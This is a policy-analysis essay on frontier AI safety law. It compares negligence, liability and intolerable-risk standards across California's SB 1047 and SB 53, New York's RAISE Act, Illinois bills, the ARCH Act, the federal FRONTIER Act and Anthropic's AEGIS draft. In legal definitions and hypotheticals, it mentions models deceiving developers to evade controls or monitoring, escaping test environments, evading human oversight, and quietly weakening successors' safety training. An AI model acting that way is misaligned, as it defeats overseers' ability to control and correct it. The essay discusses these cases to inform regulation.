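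This is a fair argument for letting developers propose the criteria, especially in the first round, but it gets weaker as the reports come in. Although each developer knows its own model best, the AI Office sees every signatory's frameworks and model reports. In the example of the two identical models, only the AI Office could notice that one company's tier is ten points higher than the other's. It could ask for an explanation and, if it was poor, press for a common minimum.

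The Commission can also overrule a developer's judgement. If its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can require safeguards or withdrawal even if the model meets the company's own criteria, so the system is legally more than self-regulation. But the Commission has to find the problem first, with a small team and usually after release. Until it first overrules a developer, companies can only guess how much risk it will let them accept.

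## US state bills: the unreasonable-risk duty and the liability alternatives

The California and New York legislatures each passed a bill with a ban the EU had left out: developers could not release a model if the danger was too great, even if their own criteria allowed it. California's governor vetoed that state's bill in 2024, and New York's governor agreed to sign New York's only if lawmakers dropped the ban. The laws the two states did enact require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.

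Both bans used the phrase "unreasonable risk", which comes from negligence law. An unreasonable-risk test can lead to a very different result from an intolerable-risk test, even though the two terms sound synonymous.

### How negligence weighs a risk

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused them real damage. The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner should have kept someone aboard if the burden of doing so (B) was smaller than the probability of a breakaway (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out a precaution is therefore negligent when:

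B < P × L

Suppose a safeguard costs an AI developer $5 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000. The expected saving is $10 million a year, so leaving the safeguard out is negligent. If it cost $20 million, the developer could leave it out without being negligent. The British cost test would probably still require it, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. If the safeguard cut the chance by only 1 in 100,000, the expected saving would fall to $1 million, and the developer could leave it out even at $5 million. Estimates for AI disasters can easily be wrong by more than this factor of ten.

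The formula also sets no limit on the risk that large enough benefits can justify. A model might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, no safeguard that would reduce that risk, and benefits of $50 billion a year. If each death is valued at $10 million, close to the figures US agencies use, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. Releasing the model would be reasonable under the formula, even though the risk is 100,000 times the limit obtained by extending HSE's criterion to a million deaths. A jury might well reject that conclusion, but an "unreasonable" risk standard would not require it to.

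In practice, juries rarely calculate anything. They consider what a careful person would have done, often starting with what others in the trade do. Hand addressed industry custom in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugs without working radios missed the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held these owners responsible because a whole industry can lag in adopting a sensible precaution. An AI developer could likewise be negligent even if it follows the same practices as its rivals.

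### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, would have turned this private-law idea into a public duty. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and expensive modified versions of those models.

Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. It also had to "take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests.

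The bill also banned developers from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". The ban covered use inside the company for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. For example, a developer could not have used a dangerous unreleased model to work on its commercial software. Training was subject only to the duty of reasonable care.

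The bill defined critical harm as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

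The bill did not say how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models. A developer therefore could not excuse its model by pointing to a rival's covered model that was equally helpful. Some companies' own thresholds leave room for that excuse, because the baseline they measure risk against shifts as rival models improve.

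#### Who would have enforced it

California's Attorney General could have sued for an injunction, damages or punitive damages. The Attorney General could also have sought civil penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If that computation cost $1 billion, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. The penalties would have applied only if the violation had hurt someone, damaged property, led to theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Injunctions had no such condition, so the Attorney General could have tried to stop a release before anything went wrong.

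In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered the quality of its protocol, how closely staff followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how its precautions compared with those for similarly powerful models. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer with a good protocol, or with precautions that matched those of its peers, could still have lost in court. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and a senior executive would have had to sign a statement about it.

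The bill answered three of the four questions fairly completely. It identified the harm, had the company judge the risk first and a court judge it later, and attached real consequences. Its only standard for how likely the harm had to be was the word "unreasonable".

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mostly to which models the bill covered, not to that word or to the idea of a safety duty. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that a law for one state might be justified. But he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting, and so put strict standards on even basic functions of a large system.

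The point about small models is fair, but it is a reason to cover them too, and the bill required a state agency to update the size threshold every year. The point about risky settings applies better to a model that screens job applicants than to one that might help make a weapon. A general-purpose model used mostly to draft emails can still answer a user's question about pathogens, and its developer does not know in advance who will ask.

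Newsom also wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. That objection was stronger in 2024, when much of the concern about frontier models rested on forecasts. He set up an expert working group, which reported in June 2025, and that September he signed a law based on its recommendations. The law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

### New York's ban and its removal

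New York's legislature passed its own ban in June 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

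"Deploy" included a company's own use of the model, again with exceptions for development and testing. A criminal's misuse of a model counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented or reduced it. The Attorney General could seek an injunction, or penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

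Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The Assembly text of the amendments, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, removes the ban and instead requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk.

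| Measure | Main obligation | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No release or commercial use "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | No deployment that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
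| SB 53 (California) | Write, implement, comply with and publish a framework | $1 million per violation |

The amended Act covers somewhat smaller disasters, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but requires developers to do less to prevent them. The Assembly text no longer mentions injunctions, and "deploy" now means only making a model available to a third party.

#### Who wanted the change

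Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported in June 2025 that two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had called for a veto of the bill. The Chamber said the bill would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups. The American Innovators Network, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a letter opposing it. The network and another trade group, NetChoice, had already lobbied lawmakers without success, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

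The warning about start-ups was weak, because the bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models, or that had bought all the rights to such a model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticized the bill more carefully. He thought some of its key definitions were too broad or unclear, and that it posed a real risk to smaller companies.

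By December, companies were urging Hochul to copy California's SB 53, and her draft did so almost word for word. It dropped the ban and the requirement for detailed safety standards, according to sources in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The American Prospect reported that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the lobbying group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for her. Supporters of the bill had also held one. It is unclear how much the lobbying and fundraisers influenced her draft. According to sources in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, Hochul had gone further than Tech:NYC asked. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill in the state Senate, said in a post quoted by Fox News that New York could lead on safety or "cave to the pressure" of big technology companies and their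 investors.

Legislators still won some concessions, City & State (2025) reported. Hochul's draft gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, but the final law gives them 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules.

Hochul's stated reason was that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This was a real problem, which the British proposal shares. But lawmakers could have addressed it without removing the ban, by telling the new office to work out what counted as an unreasonable risk, model by model if necessary.

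### What the surviving laws require

California's SB 53 was the template. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final vote, the bill takes "a very light-touch approach". Anthropic and a coalition of labour, civil society and AI safety groups supported the bill. Several trade associations opposed it or wanted further changes.

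A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that covers its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security, and internal use of models. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of the risk from internal use. The law protects certain employees who report dangers and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk.

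Catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things, according to the definitions reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
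- carried out a cyberattack, or committed what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition of the harm is useful. As in SB 1047, a developer cannot use rival models as an excuse, because information counts as already public only if it is available from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. But the definition sets no probability beyond "foreseeable and material". It mainly determines what the developer must write about, so a company that identifies a catastrophic risk and describes it accurately may still release the model.

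#### Bound by its own promises

Two developers with identical models could make different promises in their frameworks. The first might promise not to release any model that gives beginners significant help with a biological weapon, and the second to "consider additional safeguards" in that case. If tests show that both models give such help, and both companies release them after a meeting about safeguards, only the first developer has broken the law, because the second kept its promise. The public faces the same danger from both models.

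The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In California, the maximum penalty for breaking the framework is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have the duty.

An early dispute showed how much depends on the wording of these promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for high cyber risk. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. A regulator with its own standard could have judged whether the safeguards were good enough without first settling what OpenAI had meant to promise.

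These laws are still worth having. A published plan gives outsiders something to compare with the company's conduct, and an employee who sees the company ignore it has a specific breach to report. New York's office can also write rules "as needed" to implement the Act, while California's agency has less freedom to do so. New York's office could probably demand clearer thresholds, but its power to forbid a release under a transparency law is much more doubtful. Both laws may face a federal challenge, since President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that he considers burdensome.

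#### Adding auditors

Illinois's SB 315 goes further in checking compliance by requiring annual audits from 2028. California had dropped a similar requirement, which would have started in 2030, from SB 53. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test or exaggerated its security. But if the audit covers only whether the company followed its framework, a company with a weak framework can pass easily. SB 1047's auditors would have had a harder job, because they would also have checked compliance with the duty of care and the ban.

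Two other California bills concern who checks AI developers. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have the state enrol AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. This could make auditors more trustworthy without changing the standards they apply. SB 813, introduced the same year, would let state-approved private bodies set standards for developers and certify them. Certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits brought by injured people. If the private bodies competed for business, though, developers might favour whichever was easiest to satisfy.

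### Injured people and the public

No ban is in force, but American developers still face ordinary lawsuits. Negligence law protects people one at a time, which works badly for a risk spread across everyone. If a disaster that would kill a million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, the average risk to each of the world's eight billion people is about 1 in 80 million a year. Nobody has a claim over that risk, however careless the developer was, because a plaintiff generally must have been injured, not just exposed to danger.

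Developers are therefore not liable in negligence for near misses, or for many serious economic harms. If an AI-driven cyberattack closes a payment network for a week, shops that lost sales but suffered no physical damage often could not sue in negligence. A duty to society can cover both kinds of case, because the state enforces it and a developer breaches it by creating the risk. Despite its private-law vocabulary, SB 1047 worked this way, much like section 3 of Britain's 1974 Act.

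Some lawmakers and campaigners would leave AI risk to the courts but change who pays after a disaster. Their proposals differ widely, as two texts show.

### A shield for developers with a plan

In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) in the Illinois General Assembly. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before release. The threshold for critical harm is 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

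The protocol need not be demanding. It has to include a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, and an "illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take" when a model crosses a threshold. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. Complying with another state's similar framework also counts, so following California's SB 53 might be enough for immunity in Illinois.

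The case for a shield is that nobody can predict what juries will do with a new technology, and fear of one ruinous verdict could keep useful models off the market. Immunity would also reward companies for publishing their plans, so a regulator wouldn't have to force them to. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a similar exchange of immunity for disclosure at the federal level in 2025.

But the Illinois bill protects developers in the wrong cases. If a carelessly released model helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed 99 people and seriously injured nobody else, the families could sue for negligence, but if it killed 100, the developer would be immune. The bill also requires the developer to follow its protocol only "prior to the release", so a company that negligently ignored warnings from its monitoring system after release could apparently keep its immunity. Only recklessness would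 remove the immunity, and it is harder to prove that a company knowingly ignored problems if it looked less closely for them.

### Strict liability for catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, wants nearly the reverse. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for any state to adopt, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so they would have to pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution.

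Courts already apply strict liability to a few activities that stay dangerous however carefully people do them, such as blasting with explosives. The usual justification is that the people who profit from such an activity should pay for the harm it causes, instead of the people who live nearby. The ARCH Act would put the development, training and release of frontier models in this category.

Its definition of catastrophic harm includes 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 53 requires a single incident, but under this definition the deaths may accumulate over 12 months across all of one developer's models. This would cover slow harms that the state laws miss, such as a series of suicides that chatbots had encouraged. But 100 deaths is a low threshold for a developer with hundreds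 of millions of users. A medical assistant could reach it even if it saved far more people than it killed.

Companies that helped build the model would share liability, including the original developer and any other frontier developer that later enhanced it. A victim could recover full damages from any one of them, and that company could then seek the others' shares. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt, and contracts that pass the developer's liability to them would be void. A developer that published its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The Act might also help victims abroad, because it would apply wherever the harm occurred, as long as people could access the model from the state.

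Suppose a developer follows its published plan, and a terrorist uses its model to kill 500 people. Under SB 3444, the developer pays nothing unless it was reckless. Under negligence law, it pays if a careful company would have done more. Under the ARCH Act, it pays if the model caused the deaths.

### Harms too large to pay for

Even the ARCH Act can't make a company pay more than it has. If a pandemic kills a million people and each death is valued at $10 million, the loss is $10 trillion. If the developer responsible is worth $1 trillion, it would go bankrupt and the victims would recover at most a tenth of their losses.

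The shortfall also weakens the incentive to prevent the disaster. A safeguard that cuts the annual chance of this pandemic by 1 in 10,000 is worth $1 billion a year to society but at most $100 million to the developer, which can lose only its own $1 trillion. It would be worth only $1 million to a rival with $10 billion to lose. Liability therefore puts the least pressure on the developers with the least to lose, who may also be the least careful. HSE avoids this by holding rich and poor companies to the same standard.

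Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because insurers would want to inspect frontier developers before covering them and could charge careless ones more. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at about that amount. No insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss, however, and insurers would have no claims history for pricing rare disasters. The ARCH Act does not require insurance.

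Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers pay in advance for harms too large to compensate later. This would improve developers' incentives considerably if such cases usually came before a catastrophe, but a developer whose first serious accident was a catastrophe would have paid nothing in advance.

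### Proving that the model did it

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless, but still has to prove causation. After a biological attack, the attacker might be dead, and the only evidence might be a laptop containing textbooks and conversations with three different models. The developer's records may show its model's responses to the attacker, but if the attacker had downloaded the model, there may be no records.

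Causation is hard to prove even when the odds are known exactly. Suppose that out of every 100 attacks of some type, 10 succeed without the model and 15 succeed with it. Of those 15, 10 would have succeeded anyway, so the model made the difference in only a third of the successful attacks. In a civil case the victim generally has to show that the model more likely than not caused the harm, so this developer could win every time, even though its model increased the number of successful attacks by half.

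If the model raises the success rate to 25%, it makes the difference in 60% of successful attacks, and the developer could lose every case. With statistical evidence alone, a developer pays nothing until its model doubles the chance of success, and then pays for everything. Courts have sometimes dealt with this problem by dividing the damages. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman injured by a drug her mother had taken sue several manufacturers, each liable in proportion to its market share, because she could not identify which one had made the drug. The ARCH Act's shared liability covers companies that contributed to the same model, but not rivals whose separate models each helped the attacker a little.

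A duty to society largely avoids the difficulty, because the regulator has to prove how much danger the model creates, not who caused a particular death. This isn't easy either, as the calculation for a biological attack in the research proposals shows. But a regulator can order an uplift study before release, whereas a court has to judge the model's role from a single attack that it can't rerun.

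### Before any harm occurs

Supporters of liability argue that it influences companies long before a disaster, because they know they would have to pay for the damage. It also spares officials from setting a numerical limit on risk. The developer knows the most about its own model, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge to prevent harm. The argument is strong for harms that a company can imagine and afford to pay for, such as a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage.

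Liability is a much weaker deterrent for the disasters at the centre of the British proposal. If a disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, generations of executives could collect their bonuses before any court heard a case. They may also sincerely believe that the risk is close to zero, and no verdict would come in time to change their minds. After the worst disasters, there might not be a functioning court.

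Liability also makes developers pay for harm without forbidding them to take the risk. A developer that expects to earn more than it will pay in damages can go ahead, which is acceptable when money can compensate for the harm. An intolerable-risk duty would require the developer to stop if the risk were intolerable, however much it was willing to pay.

The ARCH Act lets a state's Attorney General seek an injunction, but it forbids nothing in advance. It makes developers liable for catastrophic harm, so it is hard to see what a developer would have violated before the harm occurred. A judge might find another basis for stopping a release, but would have to improvise it. SB 1047 contained a prohibition on release and gave judges the power to enforce it.

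## US federal proposals of 2026 for halting a dangerous model

Neither of the two most detailed federal proposals of 2026 includes a ban on release like SB 1047's. A developer could release a model unless an official or a judge halted it, which would require the government to establish an imminent risk of catastrophe. In practice, only a risk that met this standard would count as intolerable.

One proposal is a House bill with sponsors from both parties. Anthropic, which would have to obey the resulting law, wrote the other.

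### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It sorts these companies into tiers by their revenue and spending over the previous three years, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

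| Tier | Size | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside body to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

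A company must meet both the revenue and spending tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, which requires no framework or audit, even if it had the world's most capable model. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The emergency power, however, covers every tier.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. This improves on California's law, under which a company can protect itself by promising very little.

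The definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's and uses the same thresholds: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It is broader because it counts a model's help with a weapon if that help is "not publicly available", even if it is below expert level. It also adds cyber weapons to the usual list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

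#### Incidents that need no harm

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds do not require anyone to have suffered harm:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. (Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.)

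The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so the American bill would give a regulator much earlier warning. But the bill does not define "loss of control". If an agent broke out of a test environment and staff shut it down within the hour, the company could argue that it had never lost control of the agent.

#### Two kinds of audit

The yearly audit of large developers checks only whether the company followed its framework. An "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess, at least every six months, whether very large developers' frameworks and safeguards are good enough. The assessment would cover internal use as well as release.

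Safeguards count as "good enough" if they ensure that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", a trade-off that an intolerable-risk standard rules out.

In one way, the FRONTIER Act's test is even weaker than negligence. Suppose a model brings benefits of $5 billion a year and an expected catastrophic loss of $1 billion, and a $1 million safeguard would halve the loss. Both Learned Hand's formula and the British cost test would require the safeguard, but the Act's test would not, because the benefits already outweigh the risk even without the safeguard.

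If the assessor recommends corrections, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. The bill would penalise a failure to reply, but it leaves the question of when a correction becomes compulsory to regulations. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Injured people could sue the assessor only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

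### The Commerce Secretary's emergency power

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could be narrow, such as a ban on certain users or a halt until the company adds a particular safeguard. The procedure has four stages.

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary acts on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days.
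2. **Hearing.** The developer has ten days to request a hearing within the department, which must decide within 30 days. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. **Final order.** The Secretary makes a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. This order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding on the current facts.
4. **Court review.** The federal district court in Washington, D.C., can set aside a final order that is "arbitrary, capricious" or unlawful. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

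Courts could hear constitutional challenges at any stage, but they could not review a provisional order on other grounds until the Secretary issued a final order. The Secretary could therefore shut down a model for 45 days before any judge considered the evidence. If the provisional order lapsed without a final order, no judge would ever review that evidence, though the Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

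An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by making such changes. It would not affect copies that other people have already downloaded. A violation could cost $10 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the possible prison sentence of up to ten years for wilful violations is probably the better deterrent.

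The section would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised halts. These became a practical concern in June, when the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models. A commentary by LawAI, an American think tank, called this a "de facto licensing regime" and argued that it showed the urgent need for a statute. The protection would be incomplete because an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, might not need to use the section.

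The Secretary "may" issue an order but never has to. An assessor that finds a catastrophe imminent and the safeguards inadequate must report this within 72 hours, but a Secretary who disagreed or who cared more about economic growth could still decline to act.

### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico obtained the AEGIS Act, a bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

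Commerce could not order a model's suspension itself. It would have to ask a judge of the district court in Washington, D.C., and no other federal body could suspend a model. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

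| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| Required finding | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk from a listed cause |
| When a court is involved | After a final order | Before any halt |
| Court's approach | Sets aside arbitrary or unlawful orders | Decides everything afresh |
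| Harm to the developer | Not part of the finding | The court must consider it |
| Outside evaluators | Licensed by Commerce | Registered with Commerce but not licensed |

The draft also includes safety frameworks, reports on new models, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Hashim considers its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. But under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any stricter rule would need another act of Congress.

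#### The company's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the company had turned its June policy framework into legal language for a few congressional offices, and that the text did not contain everything it wanted. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply a meaningful standard to prevent abuse, much as they do for urgent workplace dangers. He also accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, which Anthropic had taken from California law.

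Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said parts of the draft made him "viscerally angry". In comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he objected that Commerce would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would be told to consider the harm of halting the model but not the harm of leaving it running. Because the draft also seemed to stop states from suspending models, he concluded that it would make dangerous models harder to halt than they are under existing law.

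Charlie Bullock of LawAI was more sympathetic. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for proposing a bill at all, but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on regulations and emergency shutdowns. He acknowledged that even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit the shutdown power, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse it.

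Bullock later complained that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This would also undermine the power to halt a model, because Commerce would rely heavily on the evaluators to find out that a model was dangerous. A developer could avoid a court case by hiring a lax evaluator.

#### Is it a bad bill?

The draft should be judged on its terms, even though Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its own models hard to halt. Requiring a court order is defensible, since American workplace safety officials also have to ask a judge to stop an imminent danger. Mowshowitz replies that ordinary workplace dangers are a poor comparison for irreversible mistakes. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, which is how a British inspector's prohibition notice works.

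Calvin's complaint about one-sided balancing seems slightly overstated. Commerce would have to prove an imminent risk to more than 50 people before the court considered the developer's losses, and judges normally consider the harm to both sides before granting an injunction. But it is hard to see why a company's losses should count at all after that proof, and under an intolerable-risk duty they would not.

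The FRONTIER Act makes a developer wait too long for a judge to review an order halting its model, while Anthropic's draft leaves the public exposed to a dangerous model until a judge rules. An order that took effect immediately and went before a court within a few days would address both problems.

### What "imminent" does to a safety duty

In American workplace law, an imminent danger is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure someone before the ordinary enforcement process could remove it. The definition makes sense because the ordinary process covers slower dangers. Employers must keep workplaces safe from those too, and inspectors can require them to fix a hazard that might not hurt anyone for years.

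Neither federal proposal imposes an equivalent general duty. They require frameworks, reports and assessments, but neither text itself forbids a developer to release a model whose risk is large but not imminent. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General seek an injunction against an unreasonable risk whether or not the harm was imminent.

This is a serious gap, because several of the worst risks may never become provably imminent. A model might weaken the safety training of its successors so gradually that no particular week looked like an emergency. If experts could only place the chance of disaster somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million a year, the government would also struggle to show that one was about to happen.

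A halt works best against misuse before a terrorist has got the model's help, but at that stage nobody knows that the terrorist exists. By the time the police discover a planned attack, the terrorist may already have saved the model's instructions.

A lower trigger, such as letting the Secretary halt any model with a "significant" risk, would make the power easier to abuse. A company earning $50 billion a year from a model would lose about $6 billion in a 45-day halt, so a private threat might be enough to make it fire a critic or drop a lawsuit. Mowshowitz, who wants the power to be strong, also worries that such threats could be abused.

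Requiring imminence helps prevent arbitrary halts, but it excludes slow risks. Published test methods, a duty to give reasons and a quick hearing before an independent judge also make arbitrary halts harder, without excluding those risks. The FRONTIER Act takes a small step in this direction. Before making a final order, the department must apply any methods the Secretary has published for assessing the risk, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any.

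### A 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack

Imagine a very large developer whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a biological attack that kills 10,000 people. Everyone accepts the estimate, and the attack would fail without the model's help, which is not publicly available. The model's benefits are worth $5 billion a year.

Extending HSE's criterion to 10,000 deaths gives a limit of 1 in a million a year. The model's risk is 1,000 times that limit, so under this version of an intolerable-risk duty the developer would have to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

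#### Under the FRONTIER Act

The harm is large enough to meet the bill's definition and has a cause the bill lists. The risk is foreseeable because the developer has estimated it. It is probably also "material", since 10,000 lives are at stake, though the bill sets no minimum probability for a material risk.

The outside assessor would compare the risk with the benefits. The expected loss is 10 deaths a year, or $100 million if each death is valued at $10 million. The benefits are 50 times larger, so the assessor would have to call the safeguards acceptable. It would then not have to refer the model to the Secretary, because referral is compulsory only if the safeguards are inadequate and the risk is imminent.

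The Secretary could still act without a referral, and the emergency power contains no benefit test. Whether the Secretary could halt the model would depend on the definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, the definition is met when the risk is present, even if the disaster is not close. The 1 in 1,000 chance exists today, so the Secretary could halt the model. But on this reading "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the Secretary could halt any model with a material risk of catastrophe at any time.

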